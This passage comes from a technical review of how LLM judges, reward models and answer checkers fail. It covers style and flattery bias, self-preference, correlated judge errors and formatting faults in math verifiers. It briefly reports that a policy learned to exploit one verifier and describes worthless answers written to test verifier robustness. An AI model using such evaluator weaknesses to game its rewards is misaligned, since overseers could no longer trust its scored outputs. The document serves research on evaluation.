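Thresholds that worked on planted omissions did not carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran their methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The prompt with extended reasoning caught 85.1 percent of these but also flagged 44.2 percent of the notes with no verified fault. The critical-fact rule caught 51.7 percent and flagged 22.4 percent. Real notes leave out many small things, so a method that looks for gaps finds them almost everywhere. After the researchers reset the threshold, the prompt caught 32.2 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent.

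False statements also seem harder to catch outside the planted set. The best basic judge had a $D$ of 0.94 on planted additions and alterations, and 0.83 on errors in a physician-labeled collection. But that collection has no transcripts to check against, which by itself makes the task harder.

The gap between how well judges detect false content and how well they detect missing content may be smaller for natural errors. On Bologna and colleagues' expert-annotated chest X-ray reports, the judges' error counts correlated with the experts' about equally well for both kinds of error (0.52 to 0.59). A report that omits one finding often has other faults, and a judge may respond to those. Planted omissions come without these other faults, so they are a good way to test whether a judge notices the omission itself, but they don't reliably predict how often it will reject flawed reports in use.

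Natural errors can also be subtler than the ones researchers think to plant. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from four countries marked cultural and language errors in 1,050 answers written by language models. One story set in Bangladesh took place in a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found, and judges often overlooked missing cultural context, among other kinds of error. Judges detected errors better when the researchers gave them a list of error types with examples of each.

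## Tests that change the style and keep the content

Evaluators often overlook bad style, such as the flattery in the headache reply. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, overlooked bad style in Doddapaneni and colleagues' planted-error tests. Good style may also hide bad content from an evaluator. For example, a reply that recommends an overdose may get a high score because it has tidy headings and a long explanation. To test for this, researchers have to vary style and correctness separately.

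### A polished wrong answer against a plain right one

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The right answer calls the cat an illustration of quantum superposition. A wrong version changes one word, "superposition", to "entanglement". A longer wrong version keeps that mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. An evaluator built on Llama 3 8B scored them as follows:

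| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right, plain | 4.48 |
| Wrong, plain | 4.47 |
| Wrong, longer | 4.66 |

The longer wrong answer scores 0.18 higher than the plain right one, but the two differ in both content and style. Between the two plain answers, which differ only in content, the mistake lowers the score by just 0.01. Adding the extra clause to the plain wrong answer raises its score by 0.19. The clause also makes a claim, so it changes more than style, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

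If a policy had written these three answers as one group, Group Relative Policy Optimization with division by the standard deviation would give the longer wrong answer an advantage of about 1.4 and the right answer about −0.6, so training would make the right answer less likely.

### Crossing correctness with style

RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into its own answer, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and RM-Bench keeps one right and one wrong solution. For safety, the right response is to refuse a harmful request or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming.

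Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "Easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" ones the styles match, and in "Hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. An evaluator that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three, so the gap in accuracy between Easy and Hard measures how much style affects its judgments.

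| Evaluator | Design | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward head | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Tulu 2 13B | Implicit reward model | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Implicit reward model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Judges that reason in writing did better on Hard comparisons. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained several such judges, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose Hard accuracy ranged from 59.7 to 76.7 percent. These judges solve a mathematics or coding problem themselves before comparing the answers, so they may do well by detecting more errors, even if style still influences them.

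The averages hide large differences between subjects. Skywork's Hard accuracy was 34 percent in chat, 28 percent in mathematics and 31 percent in code, so its average implies about 93 percent in safety. Formatting rarely changes the verdict in safety because a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions differ so much in content. In the other three subjects, more elaborate wrong answers beat plainer right ones about two thirds of the time.

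A high Hard score also doesn't prove that an evaluator ignores style. SOLAR was more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, so it was biased towards the plainer answers.

Some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for more information. The short chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so the short ones have to leave something out. Even the Normal comparisons don't match length exactly, because the detailed wrong chat answers are about 16 percent longer than the right ones.

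Some developers have tried to separate style from correctness by having an evaluator score them separately. Nemotron, an evaluator with 340 billion parameters, gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity, and reached 56.1 percent on Hard comparisons. But in mathematics and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also points out that style scores vary even among answers in the same style, which adds noise to the total score.

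### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features separately, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, for example by adding jargon, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both texts carried the traces that rewriting leaves.

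One study measured how often an evaluator chose the version in which the feature was stronger, and how often its choice differed from the majority vote of three people. The evaluators were four reward heads trained on the Skywork pairs and three general models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

The reward heads chose the longer version 60 percent of the time, while people chose it 34 percent of the time. The heads chose the version with jargon 48 percent of the time, and people chose it 21 percent of the time. The heads thus had almost no preference about jargon, while people usually chose the version without it. The heads disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, about as often as if their choices were unrelated. They also disagreed on more than half of the vagueness pairs, but vagueness is partly a flaw of content, since a vague answer replaces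 specific claims with general ones.

With lists, by contrast, the reward heads and people disagreed on only about 13 percent of pairs. The heads chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, and people liked it almost as much.

The judges were much more susceptible to flattery, choosing the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people and slightly under 50 percent for the reward heads. The prompt asked the judges to give a verdict before justifying it, so these results don't show what effect reasoning first would have had. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward heads still had biases involving flattery, length and overconfidence.

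The human votes are a weak standard for some features. The reported agreement rates imply that all three voters agreed on only about 16 percent of the length pairs and 22 percent of the flattery pairs, less than the 25 percent expected if each had flipped a coin. All three agreed on about 57 percent of the vagueness pairs, but those voters were the researchers themselves.

### How much comes from the training data

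Raters' tastes enter the training data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues) found that people, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly prefer answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other answer had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

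A moderate preference among raters can become an absolute one in an evaluator. Suppose raters choose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time, whatever its content. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when a list adds

$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

to the score. As a probability, this matches the raters exactly. But if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the list always has the higher score, so a program that picks the top score picks the list every time. A mistake that lowers the score by less than 0.64 will not change the result.

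This doesn't account for all of the bias. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward heads' choices and −0.12 with people's. But for length, flattery and vagueness, the correlations with raters' choices in the training data were about the same as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. So the heads must have learned some of their preference in another way. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* describes one possibility, in which training gives weight to an irrelevant feature because it correlates with a relevant one. Length, for example, might gain weight because complete answers tend to be long.

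Bharadwaj and colleagues then continued training the reward heads on 500 to 1,000 extra examples per feature. In most of these examples, GPT-4o had added the unwanted feature to the rejected answer. The heads' disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but the 3-point drop for length was within the margin of error. For lists and flattery, disagreement rose slightly, because the heads had not favoured these features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

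Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, left the Skywork pairs unchanged and altered only how much each one counted in training. They began with a trained reward head on Gemma 2 9B and sampled many slightly different settings of its weights. For each training pair, they estimated

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell - L\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on a set of test comparisons, such as the Hard ones, $\ell$ is the loss on the training pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If $\phi$ and $\ell - L$ rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the test loss. The researchers calculated the weights that should improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy, then trained a new evaluator with them.

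Hard accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6, which reduced the gap from 45 points to 17. The design, base model and pairs stayed the same, so much of the bias depended on how much weight each pair received. However, Normal accuracy fell from 70.6 to 69.1 percent, so the evaluator became less sensitive to style but no better at detecting errors. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, which probably makes the method look better than it is. But the weights also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B, so they reflect something about the pairs as well as the model.

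### Reasoning before the verdict

Writing out its reasoning could make a judge check the content and so reduce the influence of style. But the judge could also just justify a choice it has already made based on style.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one side used Markdown. People preferred the Markdown side 57 percent of the time, while four of the judges did so 73 to 97 percent of the time. Having the judges reason first reduced this style bias but left most of it in place. The study's measure of the bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for a Gemini Pro model and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

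A judge can also use its reasoning to justify the wrong choice. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Wu and Aji found that judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified this by praising the form. Chen, Li and colleagues describe two judges, built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, that reasoned differently about a pair of answers on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first, trained only by reinforcement learning, chose a list of symptoms because it was clear and well organized. The second, which had first learned from stronger models' reasoning, gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. But it wrongly objected to "vision loss", which sickle-cell disease can cause.

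Evaluators that give a direct verdict are sometimes only slightly worse than language-model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave eight decision models and several language models twelve bias tests, including some on sentiment and answer order. Beyond the changes expected by chance, irrelevant alterations changed 11.5% of verdicts for the median decision model, 9.7% for the median language-model judge of 2026 and 8.7% for the older GPT-4o.

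The judge's strength seems to matter more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias toward longer answers of 0.547 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the bias was lower.

### Judges that favour their own writing

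Like Malik and colleagues, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer in order to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. If a model ranks its own answer first and outside judges rank it third on average, the model has favoured itself by two places.

On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for answer order and for how generously each judge scored. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. The judges did not know who had written each answer, so something in the text must have caused the effect. Revealing the names reduced it by only about 8 percent, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. Author labels can matter in other settings, though. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional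 Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they push verdicts in both directions.

A judge could prefer its own text because of the wording or the content. Earlier studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) connect self-preference with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a judge's own phrasing is usually predictable to it. But a judge that has learned the wrong daily limit for paracetamol, such as 12 grams, may both write that figure and accept it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when the answers are their own, which fits either explanation. Researchers could separate the two by having another model reword each answer without changing its claims. If the preference disappeared, the wording would be its cause.

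Malik and colleagues found that reward heads favour text from their own base model. Fein and colleagues found that reward heads also favour the styles of particular models.

### The same data with a different design

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested eight evaluators from the Tulu 2.5 series, all with 13 billion parameters. The series includes a reward head and an implicit reward model for each of four preference datasets, each cut to 60,000 examples.

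| Training data | Design | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Reward head | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 19.5 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Implicit | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | −16.0 |
| StackExchange | Reward head | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 | 63.0 |
| StackExchange | Implicit | 79.5 | 63.0 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| Nectar | Reward head | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 16.1 |
| Nectar | Implicit | 86.7 | 64.3 | 25.4 | 61.3 |
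| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Reward head | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 71.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Implicit | 82.8 | 60.2 | 29.5 | 53.3 |

With the data fixed, changing the design moved the gap by 18 to 45 points, but not always in the same direction. On three datasets, the reward head favored elaborate answers more than the implicit model did. On Nectar, the implicit model favored them much more. Averaged over the four datasets, the gap was 43 points for reward heads and 35 for implicit models. Changing the data had a larger effect, with the gap varying by 55 points among the reward heads and 77 among the implicit models. Only one model was trained for each combination of design and data, so chance may account for some of these differences.

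Implicit models may vary so much because their reward is a sum of one term per token. If training raises the average term by 0.01, a 40-token answer gains 0.4 and a 400-token answer gains 4. A small increase in the average can therefore produce a strong preference for long answers, and a small decrease can produce a strong preference for short ones.

The effect of written reasoning is harder to isolate. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same preference data with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its overall RM-Bench score from 75.4 to 79.1 percent. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports a larger difference for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 80.3 percent when giving direct verdicts and 88.2 percent after reasoning. In both studies, the reasoning versions also had extra training, and the overall scores average Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.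 Wang and colleagues reduced the gap between Easy and Hard by 28 points with almost no change in the overall score, so the higher overall scores with reasoning probably come mainly from detecting more errors rather than reacting less to style.

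## Comparisons of released evaluators and how far their errors overlap

Released evaluators differ in many ways, so a leaderboard can't isolate the effect of design, but it can rule out some explanations. For example, if a small reward head beats a large judge on safety, then an evaluator can do well on safety without being large or writing out its reasoning. The most informative comparisons are between the few evaluators on a leaderboard that are alike in most respects.

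### Scores by domain on RewardBench 2

The table shows some of the RewardBench 2 scores that Malik and colleagues report for evaluators available in 2025. Guessing among the four answers to each prompt would score 25 percent.

| Evaluator | Design | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward head | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
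| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Reward head | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | Reward head | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward head | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Reward head | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
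| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 |

The two Skywork evaluators built on Llama 3.1 8B have the same design and size, but the second version scores about 15 points higher on facts and mathematics and 24 points higher on instructions. It also beats the 70-billion-parameter reward head in all four domains. Newer training data or methods must explain most of the improvement. Size matters less in the table, since doubling the Qwen3 base model from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds only two to four points per domain.

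All seven Skywork reward heads among the leaderboard's top evaluators score above 92 on safety, while the general chat models acting as judges score between 88 and 91. The preference data probably matter more here than the reward-head design. The design can't be the whole explanation, because the reward heads that Malik and colleagues trained score no higher than the judges. When the researchers replaced the Tulu preferences with Skywork's on one base model, Tulu 3 8B, safety rose from 81.1 to 88.0 and factual accuracy fell from 74.3 to 62.9. The judges may also have lost points because their providers' safety filters blocked some of the requests.

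In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the best reward head by 12 points, as theory would predict for a judge that can check an answer in writing. But the two Claude judges can also do this, and they score slightly below the two best reward heads. Written checking is therefore not enough to outperform the best reward heads, and Gemini's lead may come as much from its skill at mathematics.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on facts shows that a judge's score can depend heavily on the question it is given. To build that part of the benchmark, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the answers, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet identify the most accurate of the four, and discarded the roughly 30 percent of cases in which the two disagreed. Claude had therefore already picked the right answer to the remaining questions, but it scored only 73.3 as a judge. Under the benchmark's prompts, a judge instead chooses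 the best answer overall or rates each answer from 1 to 10, and judges often gave several answers the same rating.

The same part of the benchmark mixes errors that models made on their own with errors they were told to make. A version with only the models' own errors was harder for evaluators, which is further evidence that planted errors are easier to catch.

### RMB and JudgeBench

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) compares evaluators on more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts. Some of the harmlessness pairs contain two harmless replies, one better than the other, so an evaluator can't succeed just by preferring refusals. The scores below are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

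| Evaluator | Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Judge | 81.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Judge | 67.5 | 65.3 |
| Starling 34B | Reward head | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward head | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| Eurus 7B | Reward head | 81.8 | 69.3 |

Neither design shows a consistent pattern of strengths across helpfulness and harmlessness. Eurus matches GPT-4o on helpfulness but scores 12 points lower on harmlessness, while Starling does slightly better on harmlessness than on helpfulness. GPT-4o's lead on harmlessness is also suspect, because the labels came from GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. Human annotators agreed with those labels on only 78 percent of a sample.

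Three evaluators are built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On helpfulness, the model with only a prompt scores 67.5, a critic that Skywork trained to judge scores 72.5, and Skywork's reward head scores 78.1. Training seems to account for much of the reward head's lead over the prompted model. The rest could come from the reward head's design or from differences between its training data and the critic's.

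*RM-OPD* (2026) reports RMB scores for judges with 7 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 7B with only a prompt scores 78.4 on safety and 77.0 on code. RISE-Judge, which is built on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size and trained to judge, scores 80.4 and 84.0. The trained judge's advantage is much larger on code (7.0 points) than on safety (2.0 points).

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a new type of decision model against a generative judge and a reward head of the same size on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult judging tasks, and other public benchmarks. The decision model trailed the generative judge by 14 to 32 points and the reward head by 29 to 53, so the reward head generally scored highest.

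In the same comparison, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the generative judge's verdict on 21.9 percent of items and the reward head's on 0.2 percent. This difference does follow from the design. A reward head scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect its scores, whereas a judge that reads both together can favour whichever comes first.

### How to measure shared errors

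Two evaluators with the same accuracy may fail on the same answers or on different ones. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of answers that they judge wrongly. A common measure of error overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the errors they share by all the errors that either makes:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two error rates, and $J_{\text{chance}}$ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. If two evaluators each misjudge 10 of 100 answers and their errors are independent, they will share one error on average, an overlap of 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. If they share five errors instead, the overlap is 5 in 15, or 33 percent, which is more than six times the chance level.

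Other studies report the correlation between errors, which is 0 for independent evaluators and 1 for evaluators with identical errors. In this example it is 0.44.

### Three leading judges on the same requirements

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 items. Each item pairs a long output with one concrete requirement, called a rubric, and the model judges whether the output meets it. About two thirds of the outputs are research reports, and the rest are logs from coding agents, which average 49,000 tokens. Two groups of people labeled every item independently, and the researchers rechecked every disagreement.

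Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar balanced accuracy, at 91 to 95 percent on research and 85 to 89 percent on coding. Their scores differed more on some types of requirement. On requirements about logic in research reports, Gemini scored 95.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.4. On requirements about planning in coding, GPT-5.4 scored 92.6 and the other two scored about 83.

The judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent in research and 20.6 percent in coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the individual model than on how hard the requirement is. If their measure is the Jaccard index, a judge shares about 28 percent of its research errors and 34 percent of its coding errors with each of the other two. But the errors of independent judges with these accuracies would overlap by only about 4 percent in research and 7 percent in coding. The observed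 overlap is three to four times as high, which corresponds to an error correlation of a little over 0.2.

The judges also differed in strictness. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. In one log, an agent edited a file without reading it first, which the requirement forbade, but Gemini accepted this because the agent had just created the file. In research, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were permissive and often accepted partial reasoning, while Claude was strict. For example, Claude rejected an answer that described a suitable safeguard but didn't explicitly call it necessary.

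A model's strictness can vary with the task and the instructions. On a different task, finding faults in reasoning, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 missed 37.5 percent of the faults, although 81.7 percent of the faults it reported were real. GPT-5.4's errors were more evenly balanced between missed faults and false reports. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete compliance, Qwen3.5-27B improved by 11.8 points on coding, while Kimi K2.6 got worse by 9.2.

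### A second model as reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model finds errors the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, one of every type in the table. Claude reviewed the flawed versions in new sessions, as did three models from other companies. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each reviewer found.

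| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 48 | 35 | 48 | 58 |
| Internal inconsistency | 37 | 33 | 38 | 53 |
| Context not handled | 13 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| No way to recover from failure | 19 | 7 | 16 | 34 |
| Missing function | 19 | 17 | 14 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 found the most errors of every type, though unlike Claude it was also given the original request. Its lead was smallest on missing functions, which all four reviewers usually overlooked. This fits the evidence from clinical notes and deleted proof steps that models share a tendency to miss omissions.

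In a comparison where both reviewers saw only the finished text, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, which is 41.2 percent of those that at least one of them found. This figure isn't directly comparable to Peng and colleagues' 16.1 percent, because it measures shared discoveries and theirs measures shared mistakes. Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed 65 of the same errors, which is 57 percent of those that at least one of them missed. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54 of the same errors.

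Together, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Adding a review by GPT-5.4 clearly helped more than adding a second one by Claude. But GPT-5.4 is also a stronger reviewer, and the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4 (82 and 76 of 145 errors). Song's results therefore don't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one.

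Another weakness of the study is that a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The program worked partly by comparing the comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

### Evidence that models fail together

In larger studies, errors are often strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim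 and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for each model's accuracy and the probabilities it gives to each option.

These models were answering questions, but a model's errors in answering can also affect its judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It overrated models from its own company the most.

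*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) directly measured how correlated judges' errors were on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. Five small open models, each with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

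A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For the three strong judges, the result is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families on natural language inference and got 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where people saw none.

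A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than any single member. This was true in *SynthAVE* (2026) of a panel of 21 judges that counted as about 2.6 independent ones. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's tests, however, the best judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%).

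Adding weaker judges to a panel can make the judges' errors more independent but the panel less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, whose errors had little correlation with those of the leading models. The 11 judges were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but their majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong judges alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

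### Wrong labels can look like shared errors

Mistakes in the benchmarks may account for part of the high correlation among accurate judges. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes mislabeled items in RewardBench 2. In one of them, the answer labeled correct is a refusal, on copyright grounds, to write a television script, and an answer labeled wrong provides a harmless outline. Good judges will tend to prefer the outline and so be marked wrong on the same item.

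A few wrong labels can make judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose two judges each choose the better answer 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, and 3 percent of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to fail on 7.7 percent of items, and both appear to fail on 2.95 percent. Their apparent error correlation is 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. For judges that are right only 65 percent of the time, the same share of wrong labels produces a correlation of just 0.01. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of flipped labels and found little change, but they used the weaker judges.

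This could help explain why Peng and colleagues, whose labels were carefully checked, found lower overlap, but the tasks and models also differed. A few wrong labels can't explain the safety comparisons, where the three strong judges were wrong 29 percent of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Those judges may share a safety standard that differs from the annotators'.

### When a second evaluator helps

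Low overlap is useful only if false alarms are rare. Suppose two evaluators each miss 30 percent of flawed answers, and a program rejects an answer whenever either evaluator does. If both miss the same answers, 30 percent of flawed answers still pass, but if their misses are independent, 9 percent do. The program also rejects every sound answer that either evaluator wrongly flags. In the table, false alarms are independent too, and the gap is the percentage of sound answers that pass minus the percentage of flawed answers that pass.

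| Sound answers each evaluator rejects | Gap with one evaluator | Sound answers passed by both | Flawed answers passed by both | Gap with two evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | 90% | 9% | 81 |
| 30% | 40 | 49% | 9% | 40 |
| 40% | 30 | 36% | 9% | 27 |

If two evaluators err independently, and each misses a share $m$ of flawed answers and rejects a share $f$ of sound ones, rejecting every answer that either one rejects changes the gap between the rejection rates for flawed and sound answers by $m(1-m) - f(1-f)$, compared with using one alone. When both $m$ and $f$ are below one half, the second evaluator helps only if false alarms are less common than misses. The judges in C2-Faith wrongly reported errors in whole solutions far more often than they missed them, so they would do worse in such a pair than alone. The best second evaluator misses different flaws from the first but wrongly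 rejects the same sound answers.

Using two reviewers means accepting the false alarms of both. In Song's results, only about 30 percent of the reviewers' comments matched a planted error. Some of the others may have identified real faults that nobody had planted, but many were probably false alarms. Some false alarms came from gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, as when one reported that a tool mentioned in the text did not exist.

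Running the same evaluator several times and taking the majority vote doesn't remove its systematic errors. Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each coding requirement nine times, and it was wrong more often than right on 19.8 percent of the requirements. On these, a single vote was correct 10.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote was never correct. Majority voting did correct occasional errors on the other requirements.

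### Answer checkers that fail on formatting

Rule-based programs that check mathematical answers can make most of their mistakes over formatting rather than mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break, so that every rejection was a mistake. The audit covered four widely used checkers, two of them configurations of the same program, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

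The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the equivalent answers they were supposed to handle. The two configurations of one program disagreed on 49.9 percent of pairs. In that program's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the wrongful rejections.

That share depends partly on the mix of tests, because about half of them changed only spaces or punctuation. The default configuration rejected 37.2 percent of those variants and 37.5 percent of the variants in set notation. Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce these variants in the same proportions. The audit shows which formats a checker fails on, but not how many of a policy's correct answers it would reject during training.

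One checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer it could process when the correct value was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. A developer could reduce wrongful rejections by accepting an answer whenever any of several checkers does, but including this one would also let these errors through.

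## Training a model against evaluators of different designs

A checker that rejects correct answers doesn't reward the policy for them, so a more flexible evaluator should train a better policy. Huang and colleagues tested this in mathematics by training the same policy with several evaluators. Some of the flexible evaluators helped, but the policy learned to exploit one of them.

### Adding a language model to a rule-based checker

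In Huang and colleagues' static tests, the weakest of three rule-based checkers, which mostly compares strings of text, rejected an average of 14 percent of correct answers. The checker they used in training, from the company Hugging Face, rejected about 7 percent. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, it rejected 53 percent.

The training setup combined this rule-based checker with a language model. The rules check every answer first, and the language model compares only the rejected ones with the reference answer. It can therefore correct wrongful rejections, but whenever it accepts a wrong answer, the model being trained receives a reward that the rules alone would have withheld.

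The model being trained was Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 41.0 on six mathematics tests before training. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for detecting correct answers among those the rules had not passed. To measure robustness, the researchers also wrote 13 types of worthless answer for 471 problems and counted how many each verifier accepted.

| Model added to the rules | Writes a check first | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted (%) | Policy's average score |
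|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, untuned | Yes | 68 | 49 | 12.3 | 57.3 |
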